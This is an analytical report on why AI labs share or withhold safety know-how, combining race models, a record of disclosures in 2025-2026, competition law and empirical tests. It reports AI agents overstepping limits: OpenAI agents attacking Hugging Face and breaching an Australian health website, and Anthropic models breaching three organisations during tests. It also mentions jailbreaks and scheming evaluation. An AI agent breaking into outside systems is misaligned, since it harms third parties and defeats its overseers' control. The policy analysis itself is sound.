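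The two sets of models give different results on openness mainly because of timing. If labs can see a rival's progress and respond before the race ends, openness supports restraint. If the last stage is so short that each lab effectively makes one choice, news that the race is close could lead both to cut back on safety.

### Why a rival may ignore a warning

Evidence of danger also raises a problem of trust. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other. In the model, labs may demand very strong evidence before they act because they fear losing their position in the race. Selective disclosure that makes a danger look worse can also destroy trust in the evidence they share.

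To illustrate the first result with the running example, suppose two labs are level in the last stage and a safety project would halve a lab's speed. Leaving accidents aside, each lab's position is worth 40.9 if neither starts the project and 33.3 if both do. If only one does, its position is worth 23.5 and its rival's is worth 52.9. If the danger is real, each lab that skips the project has a 60% chance of an accident that leaves both labs with nothing.

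| Chance that the danger is real, in both labs' view | What the labs do |
|---|---|
| below 22% | neither starts the project, and both are better off that way |
| 22% to 62% | both would gain if both started it, but each would rather skip it |
| 62% to 86% | each starts it only if it expects the other to |
| above 86% | each starts it whatever the other does |

The first result is called a hysteresis trap in the model, meaning that the outcome depends on where the labs began. In the example, two labs that have started the project continue until their belief in the danger falls below 62%, while two labs that have not started may wait until that belief passes 86%. A warning that convinces both labs that the danger is 80% likely may therefore change nothing.

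A lab also has a motive to exaggerate the danger. If there is none, frightening its rival into starting the project alone raises the value of the lab's position from 40.9 to 52.9.

A lab can exaggerate danger without inventing anything, by publishing only the tests that raise an alarm. A rival that suspects this may not be persuaded even by a genuine result. Suppose the rival initially puts the chance of danger at 20%. A test raises an alarm 95% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not, so one alarm raises the rival's estimate to 83%. But if the rival assumes the lab ran ten independent tests and would have published any alarm, its estimate rises only to 38%, because ten tests would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time even if there were no danger.

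The lab could publish all ten results, but the rival would have to trust that there were only ten. Labs could make that number easier to check by announcing their tests before running them.

Rivals may also suspect the opposite bias, that a lab is understating the danger. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their own systems. If a lab reassured its customers while warning its competitors of danger, both groups would have good reason to doubt it.

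Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a limited disaster that reveals a greater danger. In its winner-takes-all model, such a disaster is unlikely to change the race much unless it also changes what the players stand to gain or lose, for example by leading regulators to impose liability. It may even speed up the race, depending on how the players rate themselves against their rivals.

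Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, since higher risk favours restraint in their model. The firms in it keep earning money while they hold back, whereas a player that falls behind in a winner-takes-all race may lose nearly everything. A warning is therefore more likely to encourage restraint among labs with profitable businesses outside the race for the largest prize.

### What makes a warning believable

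The early warning model's remedy is evidence rivals can almost verify for themselves. In the example, suppose the rival has discounted the lab's alarm, leaving its estimate at 38%, and then runs the test once itself. A second alarm raises the estimate to 92%, enough for the rival to start the project alone. If the test finds nothing, the estimate drops to 3%.

But to reproduce the result, the rival may need a model in which the same danger appears, and a rival far behind may not have one. Close rivals can check a warning most easily, but they are also the most likely to cut safety once they learn how close the race is.

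An outside evaluator could help with both problems. It could repeat the test on the lab's own model, check how many other tests the lab had run, and report the danger without revealing how the model works. A neutral body could also collect such reports from every lab. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators.

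A body that is independent of the labs can still give an inaccurate warning. The workshop's participants also discussed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. An AI evaluator that depends on labs for money or access could face similar pressure. The early warning model comes with a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published argument that an AI system is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). A common scoring method could make it harder for an evaluator to soften its findings unnoticed.

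A lab can also support its warning by taking a step that would leave it worse off if the warning were false, such as starting the safety project itself. In the running example, a lab that knows there is no danger gains 12.0 if its rival alone starts the project. If it has to start the project too, the value of its position falls from 40.9 to 33.3, so it has no reason to lie. A lab that is certain the danger is real has a position worth only 6.5 if neither lab acts, so it gains by starting the project and persuading its rival to follow.

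The rival must be able to see that the safety project continues, or the lab could abandon it once the rival had slowed down. The project must also require a real sacrifice from the lab. A lab that a chip shortage had already slowed would give up little by announcing a safety project, so its warning would deserve less trust.

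## What AI labs have shared and withheld

In 2025 and 2026, AI labs mostly shared information with each other about dangers, such as ways to break a model's safeguards, signs of an attack and the results of safety tests. Much less public evidence shows that they exchanged methods for making a model safe. When a lab's own system broke into someone else's, outsiders sometimes waited months for an explanation.

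| Date | Who disclosed | What they disclosed | To whom | How soon | What they held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from March 2025 | members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group | weaknesses in models, threats and dangerous capabilities | each other | unknown | from the public, the contents and each member's contribution |
| 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | results of safety tests on each other's models | the public | after the models' release | results for unreleased models |
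| by April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | signs that someone was copying a model | each other | unknown | whatever they feared competition law might forbid |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | the public | three to four months for the earliest | unclear |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face | the public | about six weeks | unclear |
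| September 2026 | OpenAI | an agent's breach of an Australian health website | the Australian government | about three months | unclear |
| December 2026 | eight technology companies | advice to change encryption methods | the public | unknown | the discoveries behind the advice |

Private exchanges leave little public record. For several of these entries, the only account comes from the companies or an organisation they support.

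### Private warnings between labs

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional hearing in June 2026 that it had six members, the founders plus Amazon and Meta. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

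- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control

A jailbreak that works on one model may work on another, so a warning can help a rival fix its model without making that model more capable. Information about a dangerous capability, however, also reveals some of the discloser's progress. The announcement first mentions sharing "capability advances", but its definition covers only capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The sharing is voluntary, and none of the three categories covers research that simply makes models better.

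Before the agreement, the Forum had tried briefing members on work that another member was publishing anyway. It alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreaks Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared information of all three kinds by February 2026, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The protocols are the closest thing in the record to a private exchange of safety know-how, but the Forum did not describe them or say which members had supplied them. It said the exchange had helped members make their models safer but gave no figures. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had already noted that few details of the arrangement were public. An outsider therefore can't tell whether every member contributes or some mostly receive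 information.

The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. It planned to develop other material too sensitive to publish and to share it with a wider group. It also planned a trial exchange with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. This would fill a gap, since neither Elon Musk's AI company nor any Chinese or European lab is a member.

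### Sharing to stop others from copying

By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to protect their models from copying, as the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported. They were worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The new model can reproduce many of the older one's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Labs often distil their own models to make smaller versions, and object only when someone else does it without permission.

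The three labs share information to detect these attempts, identify who is behind them and stop them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Cybersecurity companies have long exchanged data on attackers in the same way.

The member labs were now using a channel set up for sharing safety information to limit what their competitors could learn. They have both commercial and safety reasons for doing so. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with the findings. A model copied this way may also lack the original's safeguards. It is hard to tell how much each reason matters, and the labs had not shown how much of China's progress depends on copying.

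They also made some of their evidence public. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had extracted its model's abilities. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee, and Google reported an increase in attempts to extract its models. These statements may have helped other labs watch for the same behaviour, but they also supported the companies' case for government action.

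### Testing a rival's model

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published what they found. A lab has less opportunity to publish only flattering results when a rival chooses the tests. The rival has a reason to emphasise bad results, but here each lab knew that the other was about to report on its models too.

Felstead points out that the exercise covered only models already released to the public, which is an important weakness. The results came too late to affect the decision to release them, and neither lab learned what the other was developing. The labs also gave up little by taking part, because each could have tested its rival's public models without permission, although cooperation may have made the tests more thorough.

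Testing before release would be more useful for safety and would reveal more about each lab's progress. Felstead also suggests that labs could tell each other about near misses, pool computing power for safety work, or jointly build models purely for testing. The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic is the only direct collaboration between labs that Felstead describes as having taken place.

### Research papers and model reports

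Labs have become more guarded about research that could help a competitor. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led from Stanford University, roughly measures how much companies publish. It scores each company on 100 indicators of what it discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition used some new indicators and assessed some companies for the first time. The index measures openness in general,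 so a company could score badly while publishing a good deal of safety research.

### How soon labs reported incidents

An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions on its own, such as browsing websites or running programs. In 2026, leading labs' agents broke into other organisations' systems several times, and the labs had to decide whom to tell and when.

From 11 to 13 July, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The full explanation came about six weeks after the attack, on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and Redwood Research and METR published independent ones. Outsiders therefore did not have to rely on OpenAI's version alone.

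In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects had been minor.

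Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which its models breached three organisations during faulty tests going back to April.

Part of each delay may be the time the lab took to notice what had happened. OpenAI, for instance, could not have explained the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July. A lab also needs time to investigate and fix a weakness before publicising it. But three months is a long time for the owner of a breached website to wait, because an owner who does not know about the breach cannot check for damage or take protective measures.

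All these incidents had victims outside the lab, who could have found the breach and gone public first. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a near miss within a lab, so the lab can more easily keep it secret. The public record may therefore make labs look more open about their accidents than they are.

### What the law compels

A Frontier Model Forum document distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Developers can share information voluntarily before anything has gone wrong, and it can travel in any direction. Incident reports usually go only from the company to an authority, within a fixed period after the event. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) added that a developer could also choose to inform a government early, for example about a new capability or the first results of its own tests.

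Felstead notes that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. Providers must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model they release. They may remove trade secrets from both. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law's definition of such incidents focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a breach that hurts nobody may not count.

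Australia may go further. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a regulator that could fine frontier AI companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, as the law firm Piper Alderman explains in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The plans had no start date and did not define which companies they would cover. Piper Alderman also noted that the announcement set no limit on how the government could use what a company reports. A company could therefore fear that its report would be used as evidence against it, particularly since the government was also considering new criminal offences. A government-commissioned review did recommend looking into protections for those who report incidents and near misses.

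These laws may give rivals little safety know-how directly. A rival can read a published framework or model report, but an incident report goes to an official who may keep it confidential. Labs that want to learn from each other's incidents still have to share the lessons voluntarily or persuade the official to pass them on.

In the White House accord of September 2026, which has no legal force, six companies agreed to stricter internal controls and outside auditors. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they had until the end of December to hire an auditor and aimed to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The accord commits the companies to disclosing more to their auditors and boards, but not to telling each other anything.

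Signatories of the November 2026 Paris call for AI safety and security promised to publicly disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, allow some independent testing and give early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that it is not clear how anyone will enforce these promises.

### A warning without the discovery

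In December 2026, several companies warned the public but kept the reason secret. On 30 November, Anthropic had announced a discovery that might eventually affect post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both Anthropic and outside experts thought the discovery had little practical importance.

Two days later the US National Security Agency announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. That night eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* is two sentences long and contains no technical detail.

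At least one company outside the AI industry knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed but could not yet reveal everything, according to The Standard's *'Do not ignore this'*. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so it can protect a lot of people by acting early.

Organisations can replace their encryption without knowing how it might fail, and keeping the method secret gives attackers less information. But secrecy also makes the warning hard to judge. In another statement, the National Security Agency and two other government bodies said that recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. The White House said on 3 December that the companies in its accord and government officials had repeated the less alarming assessment. Organisations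 deciding that week how much to spend on new encryption had no evidence of their own to use.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed setting up a joint organisation for safety standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already talking when Dario Amodei published his call for slower development on 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two.

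The standards body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in late September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. As of early December, there was no public sign of a launch. OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working on a standards body, but the details of SAFA come from unnamed sources.

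The companies originally wanted the government to be involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says they modelled SAFA on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA answers to a government regulator, but SAFA would not.

The White House had considered a joint body with the industry and drafted an order for it. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. This account comes from 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting.

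According to the same summary, SAFA's four main tasks would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how labs should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of SAFA's planners doubted that the center had enough resources.

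None of these tasks requires labs to share safety methods with each other. Labs could still learn more from each other if the rules on incidents require them to publish reports or send them to other members. If only SAFA's staff see the reports, other labs might not learn from them. Common tests could also help a lab trust a rival's results.

Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could make it harder for new competitors to enter the market, because three leading firms would help decide which models need testing and what counts as passing. Developers of open models might have little say. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new body.

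### Labs that take no part

No arrangement includes all the leading developers. The next table shows which arrangements five companies had joined or helped plan by early December 2026.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA plan | White House accord | Paris call | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
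| Google | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Meta | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Mistral | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Belonging to a group that shares warnings shows only that a company has agreed in principle to share them. Meta, for example, belongs to such a group, but outsiders don't know how much it contributes.

Meta objects to common standards. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. A company can hold that view and still publish safety research or warn a rival. The position is weaker when one company's failure harms others, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

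The Open Secure AI Alliance is open to a much wider group. Nvidia announced it in July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face, to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. It has more than 100 members, including Microsoft and Hugging Face, and the non-profit Linux Foundation runs it. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members in October.

At a conference that month, someone asked Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, whether the alliance was only symbolic. He replied that its success depends on how well its members work together, and accepted that some will ask whether sharing is in their company's interest (Tech.eu, *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance*, 2026). He also said that hundreds more companies were waiting to join. That suggests interest, but the number of tools that members release and use would be a better measure of success.

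### What competition law allows

Labs that exchange information also have to consider competition law. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal whatever the firms' reasons. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm, an approach known as the rule of reason.

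Courts would probably judge a warning about a jailbreak under the rule of reason, and the warning would be easy to defend because it helps another lab repair a fault and has nothing to do with prices. The legal risk grows if the labs also discuss when each plans to release its next model. If two labs agreed not to undercut each other's prices, a court could treat the agreement as price fixing even if their aim was to fund more safety research.

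An agreement to slow down carries more legal risk than an exchange of warnings, because it restricts output. Felstead examines a proposal by Alaga and Schuett (2023) in which labs pause work on a type of model when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about.

| Why the labs pause | Risk under US competition law |
|---|---|
| each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | little |
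| the labs have signed a contract with each other | considerable |
| each lab has promised the same auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | significant, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help the defence |
| a law requires it | none |

SAFA's place in this table would depend on what it did. US law already applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop technical standards, so common tests and rules for auditors would be fairly safe legally. If SAFA also told every lab to stop when one lab's model failed, it would be much more like the shared auditor.

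OpenAI's charter promises that if a project with similar values and a concern for safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI could stop on its own, but helping would require some agreement with the other project, and Felstead thinks a court might see that as two competitors agreeing to restrict output. The question may never come up, since the charter does not define such a project or say exactly when the promise applies.

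Anthropic has asked for clearer rules since at least 2024, when it urged regulators to issue guidance on how AI companies may coordinate on safety. In September 2026 it proposed a limited government waiver, according to Business Today. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, disagreed. He said the three labs did not need a waiver to work together on safety, and noted that airlines already work together on it.

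The two companies may have different activities in mind. Amodei wants labs to slow the development of their most advanced systems, and agreeing to do so together would probably be risky without a waiver. Lehane was defending talks about safety, and most of what the labs have shared would be easier to justify. But his confidence is hard to reconcile with what people familiar with the exchange on distillation said in April, which was that uncertainty about competition law was limiting it. That exchange may be unusually sensitive because it involves several companies acting together against a competitor.

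Legal doubt can prevent useful sharing even if the labs would win in court. In an earlier version of the running example, the leader gained 5.0 by giving away a fully separable safety method. A 5% chance of a lawsuit that cost it 100 would cancel that gain. A federal promise not to sue would not remove the risk, because state attorneys general and private companies can also bring cases.

An act of Congress could offer more protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would cover much of what the Forum's members already exchange, but a joint slowdown goes beyond sharing information and would probably need a separate exemption. In September 2026 a person familiar with the proposal said it had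 become part of the annual defence bill, though Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year.

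## How well the models match the labs' record

The models differ on which lab should disclose know-how and when. The table lists the behavior to expect from AI labs under each view.

| View | Who discloses | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a lead | the leader | safety methods that make rivals no faster, and no capability results | at any time, unless the saving would keep a rival from quitting | any rival |
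| Scaring rivals off | the leader | proof of good but not outstanding progress | before costly development | all rivals |
| Spoiling the prize | the laggard | results that block a patent, or a free model | when the leader is close to winning | the public |
| Selling know-how | the leader | finished research | early, or sometimes late if a laggard might quit | a rival that pays |
| Preventing accidents | any lab that a rival's accident could harm | separable safety methods | once rivals can cause serious accidents | every rival that could cause one |
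| Buying restraint | the leader | older capability results | when the gap is neither small nor large | a laggard that agrees to stop |
| Warning | any lab | evidence of danger, perhaps exaggerated | when a rival might slow down in response | rivals and often the public |

### Who is ahead

Most of these predictions depend on a lab's position, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

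The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but it often passed between two models from the same firm. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 for another 98. According to scores Epoch AI published in July 2026, an OpenAI model led for all but 23 days between 10 June 2025 and the end of June 2026. Google interrupted that run with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

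The margins are often too small to tell who leads. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that the model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the index by one point. In Epoch AI's July scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.29 to 161.00. That difference equals about a week of progress at the previous year's pace, and the uncertainty around each score spans more than ten points.

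Most of the models assume a lead that both firms know about and that lasts until someone makes a breakthrough. Their results change if the lead is brief. Suppose the laggard in the running example also draws level without any effort after seven weeks on average, perhaps because the leader's results leak. The leader's position is then worth 43.3 instead of 59.5, and giving away its finished stage lowers that value by 2.4 instead of 18.6. The laggard's position is worth 37.4 instead of 14.05, so at a running cost of 16 the laggard would stay in a race that it would otherwise quit. If the lead lasts six months on average, giving away the stage lowers the value of the leader's position by 6.6.

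However, first place on the index is a poor sign that a lab has completed a stage. Two labs could swap places every few weeks for two years while both were still working on the same stage. The index also covers few unreleased models, so a lab may know it is ahead or behind well before the scores show it.

Revenue shows how large a business a lab has to protect. In the models of shared loss, a lab with more to lose gains more from making its rivals safer, whether or not its own AI model is the best. Computing power reflects a lab's speed more than its progress so far. In the running example, a laggard that works twice as fast as the leader has a 44% chance of winning, and one that works more than about 2.4 times as fast is the favourite. A lab could therefore be behind on the index, ahead in revenue and likely to win, so anyone testing the models has to specify which of these counts as being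 "ahead".

Gaps between groups of labs last longer. Every AI model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Race models that assume a known, lasting gap fit these comparisons better than they fit the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic.

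### Guarding a lead

The secrecy models fit the labs' record on capability research fairly well. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training method when it released the model, and GPT-4 then led for almost a year. Google DeepMind's delay on strategic papers became public in April 2025, after OpenAI's models had led the index for six months. So a lab can become secretive without being in first place. This still fits the models if the lab has rivals behind it, as all the best-known labs do.

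The same models predict that a leader will share safety methods that don't speed anyone up, unless sharing them would keep a rival from quitting the race. Outsiders can't test this prediction against the public record, because it doesn't show which members of the Frontier Model Forum supplied the safety protocols the Forum has mentioned.

### Scaring rivals off

In Gill's model, a leader publishes to make its rival quit, but keeps a very good result secret if the rival could use much of what publication would reveal. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, nearly four months before releasing it, with test scores well above o1's. Test scores reveal little about method, so Gill's model could explain why OpenAI announced such a good result. But OpenAI may equally have been trying to attract customers, and there is no sign that the announcement made any leading lab quit. A proper test of the model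 would need the results that labs chose to hide, which outsiders can't see.

A laboratory experiment gives better evidence of how people react when they see that they are behind. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 two-player races with 94 participants. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, which added the same number of points to their total and cost them 0, 0.2 or 0.8 respectively. If both made some effort, each received an extra point to represent a spillover. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, worth five Canadian dollars, and tied players shared it. Each player could see the other's total throughout.

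In half the races at least one player began with no points, and in the other half both players began with eight or more. The table shows average effort by position.

| Player's position in the round | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

This order matches the prediction of Grossman and Shapiro's theory. Level players also wasted the most. In long races that began level, the pair earned 27% less than they could have, compared with 14% less when one player began four points ahead. But Kassab and Xie report that leaders invested no more than followers in an earlier experiment by Zizzo (2002), which doesn't fit the theory.

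Players who were behind gave up much less readily than the theory predicts. It predicts that a player two points behind will quit at once, but players in that position made no effort only 21% of the time and chose the highest effort 61% of the time. Even four points behind, they kept going in nearly half of rounds. They rarely won by persisting, since players who began ahead won about 95% of their races.

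Continuing to compete cost these players at most 20 cents a round, so a firm losing millions might quit sooner. Still, the result counts against the idea that proof of a lead is enough to make rivals drop out. The experiment can't show when a firm would choose to disclose, because the spillovers were automatic. Players' effort was about 0.8 higher, on the scale from 0 to 2, after a round with a spillover. But a spillover happened only when both players had made an effort, so part of that difference comes from pairs who were already competing.

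### Spoiling the prize

AI labs rely more on secrecy than on patents, so their record is not a real test of defensive publication. Open models more closely match the idea of a laggard reducing the value of the prize. They lag by four months, so the labs releasing the most capable open weights are usually behind. Leaders also release weights, but for weaker models. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored below its own o1 from the previous December. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored nearly ten points higher, without releasing the weights.

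In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout, which was at least 12 points behind the best model on Epoch AI's index. A year later, its Muse Spark was only about three points behind, and Meta offered access to the model without releasing the weights. This fits the laggard's motive, but it is a single case, and Meta may have had other reasons for the change. For example, a lab that expects to earn little from a weak model has less to lose by giving it away, even if it has no wish to hurt the leader.

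### Selling early and stopping later

None of the known exchanges between labs involved a fee, so they aren't a direct test of the prediction that paid sharing declines as a race goes on. Labs have become more guarded about publishing capability research since 2023, which fits the general idea that sharing declines. But in the same period, the leading labs began exchanging information about dangers. A model that treats all know-how alike can't explain both changes.

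In Erkal and Minehart's model, the prediction also depends on how much the runner-up can earn. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong argues that if the best model's edge over its rivals has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. That would favour early sharing. However, a small edge today doesn't rule out a much larger reward for whoever first automates AI research.

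Evidence from other industries is more direct. *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Oxley and Sampson, 2004) examined 208 alliances among electronics and telecommunications equipment companies. In 63% of them the partners collaborated only on research and development, and in the rest they also shared manufacturing or marketing. Joint production and marketing expose more of what a company knows, so firms that fear what a partner could learn can be expected to keep an alliance narrow.

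Direct competitors did keep their alliances narrower. Oxley and Sampson treat a shared home country as a sign of direct competition, though they admit it is an imperfect one. For a typical alliance between two companies, at least one of them a market leader, their estimates imply a 42% chance of going beyond research if the partners came from different countries, but only 23% if they came from the same one. Partners in the same line of business also tended to keep their alliances narrower, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

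Alliances were broader when neither partner was a market leader. For partners from different countries, the estimated chance of going beyond research then rose from 42% to 60%. This suggests that firms with more to protect share less, although the effect weakens after accounting for differences between countries' legal systems and trade barriers.

These findings support the view that competitors cooperate more easily when their work is far from the market. They don't show that the same partners share less over time, because Oxley and Sampson compare different alliances. Competitors may also protect themselves in another way, as *Choosing Between Safeguards* argues that they are more likely to set up a jointly owned company, in which each can watch what the other learns. An experiment by Silipo (2005) matches the prediction about timing more closely. As Kassab and Xie describe it, players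 who started level were more likely to cooperate than unequal ones, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish.

Biotechnology seems to fit as well. In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) examined alliances at every stage from early discovery to regulatory approval. Erkal and Minehart report that most began at the earliest stages, before animal studies. Only one covered a product that regulators had already approved.

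But most of these partners weren't rivals. Typically, a small research firm supplied the science and a pharmaceutical company the money. The small firm's need for cash can explain an early deal even if it didn't fear later competition. In 1978 the drug-delivery firm ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. It gave the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy eight of the eleven seats on its board. ImmuLogic feared bargaining from a weak position, so it raised money on the stock market in May 1991 and waited until December to announce an alliance. It kept much more control than ALZA had.

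In the working-paper version, *The Control of Strategic Alliances*, Lerner and Merges analysed 200 contracts and also found that financially healthier small firms kept more control. For AI, this suggests watching a lab's funding as well as its distance from the market. A lab running short of money may sell know-how that a richer lab at the same distance would keep.

### Accidents, restraint and warnings

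The record partly fits the view that labs share safety know-how because accidents harm everyone. The Forum's members exchange information about jailbreaks and threats without payment, as one would expect if each lab feared the others' failures. But the exchange leaves out several leading developers. If preventing accidents were the only aim, the members would want to include any lab that could cause one, especially a careless one. Competition law, security concerns and doubts about whether an outsider would contribute could all explain why they haven't included these developers.

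No lab is known to have offered capability research in return for a rival's promise to stop. This is consistent with Stafford and Trager's model, which predicts no deal when rivals are nearly level or when neither can check what the other is doing. It would be stronger evidence against the model if a laggard a few months behind offered to stop in a way others could verify and the leader refused to share anything.

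Labs have issued warnings, but a warning alone isn't enough to tell whether a lab is sincere or wants to slow its rivals. The encryption warning doesn't fit well with a wish to slow rivals, because the companies issued it together and didn't use it to ask any AI lab to slow down. Incident reports are even weaker evidence of motive when the victim could have gone public first.

### Other reasons to disclose

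A lab may publish safety research for reasons unrelated to the race. Each reason should leave a different trace.

| Reason | What the lab would disclose | Evidence that would separate it from a race motive |
|---|---|---|
| recruitment | papers with named authors and enough detail to impress specialists | publication rises with hiring, whether the lab is ahead or behind |
| reputation | favourable results, with plenty of publicity | publication rises after a scandal, and unfavourable results stay private |
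| regulators | whatever a law or an official asks for | labs in every position change what they publish at about the same time |
| customers | evidence that current products are reliable | disclosures concern products on sale and say little about internal models |
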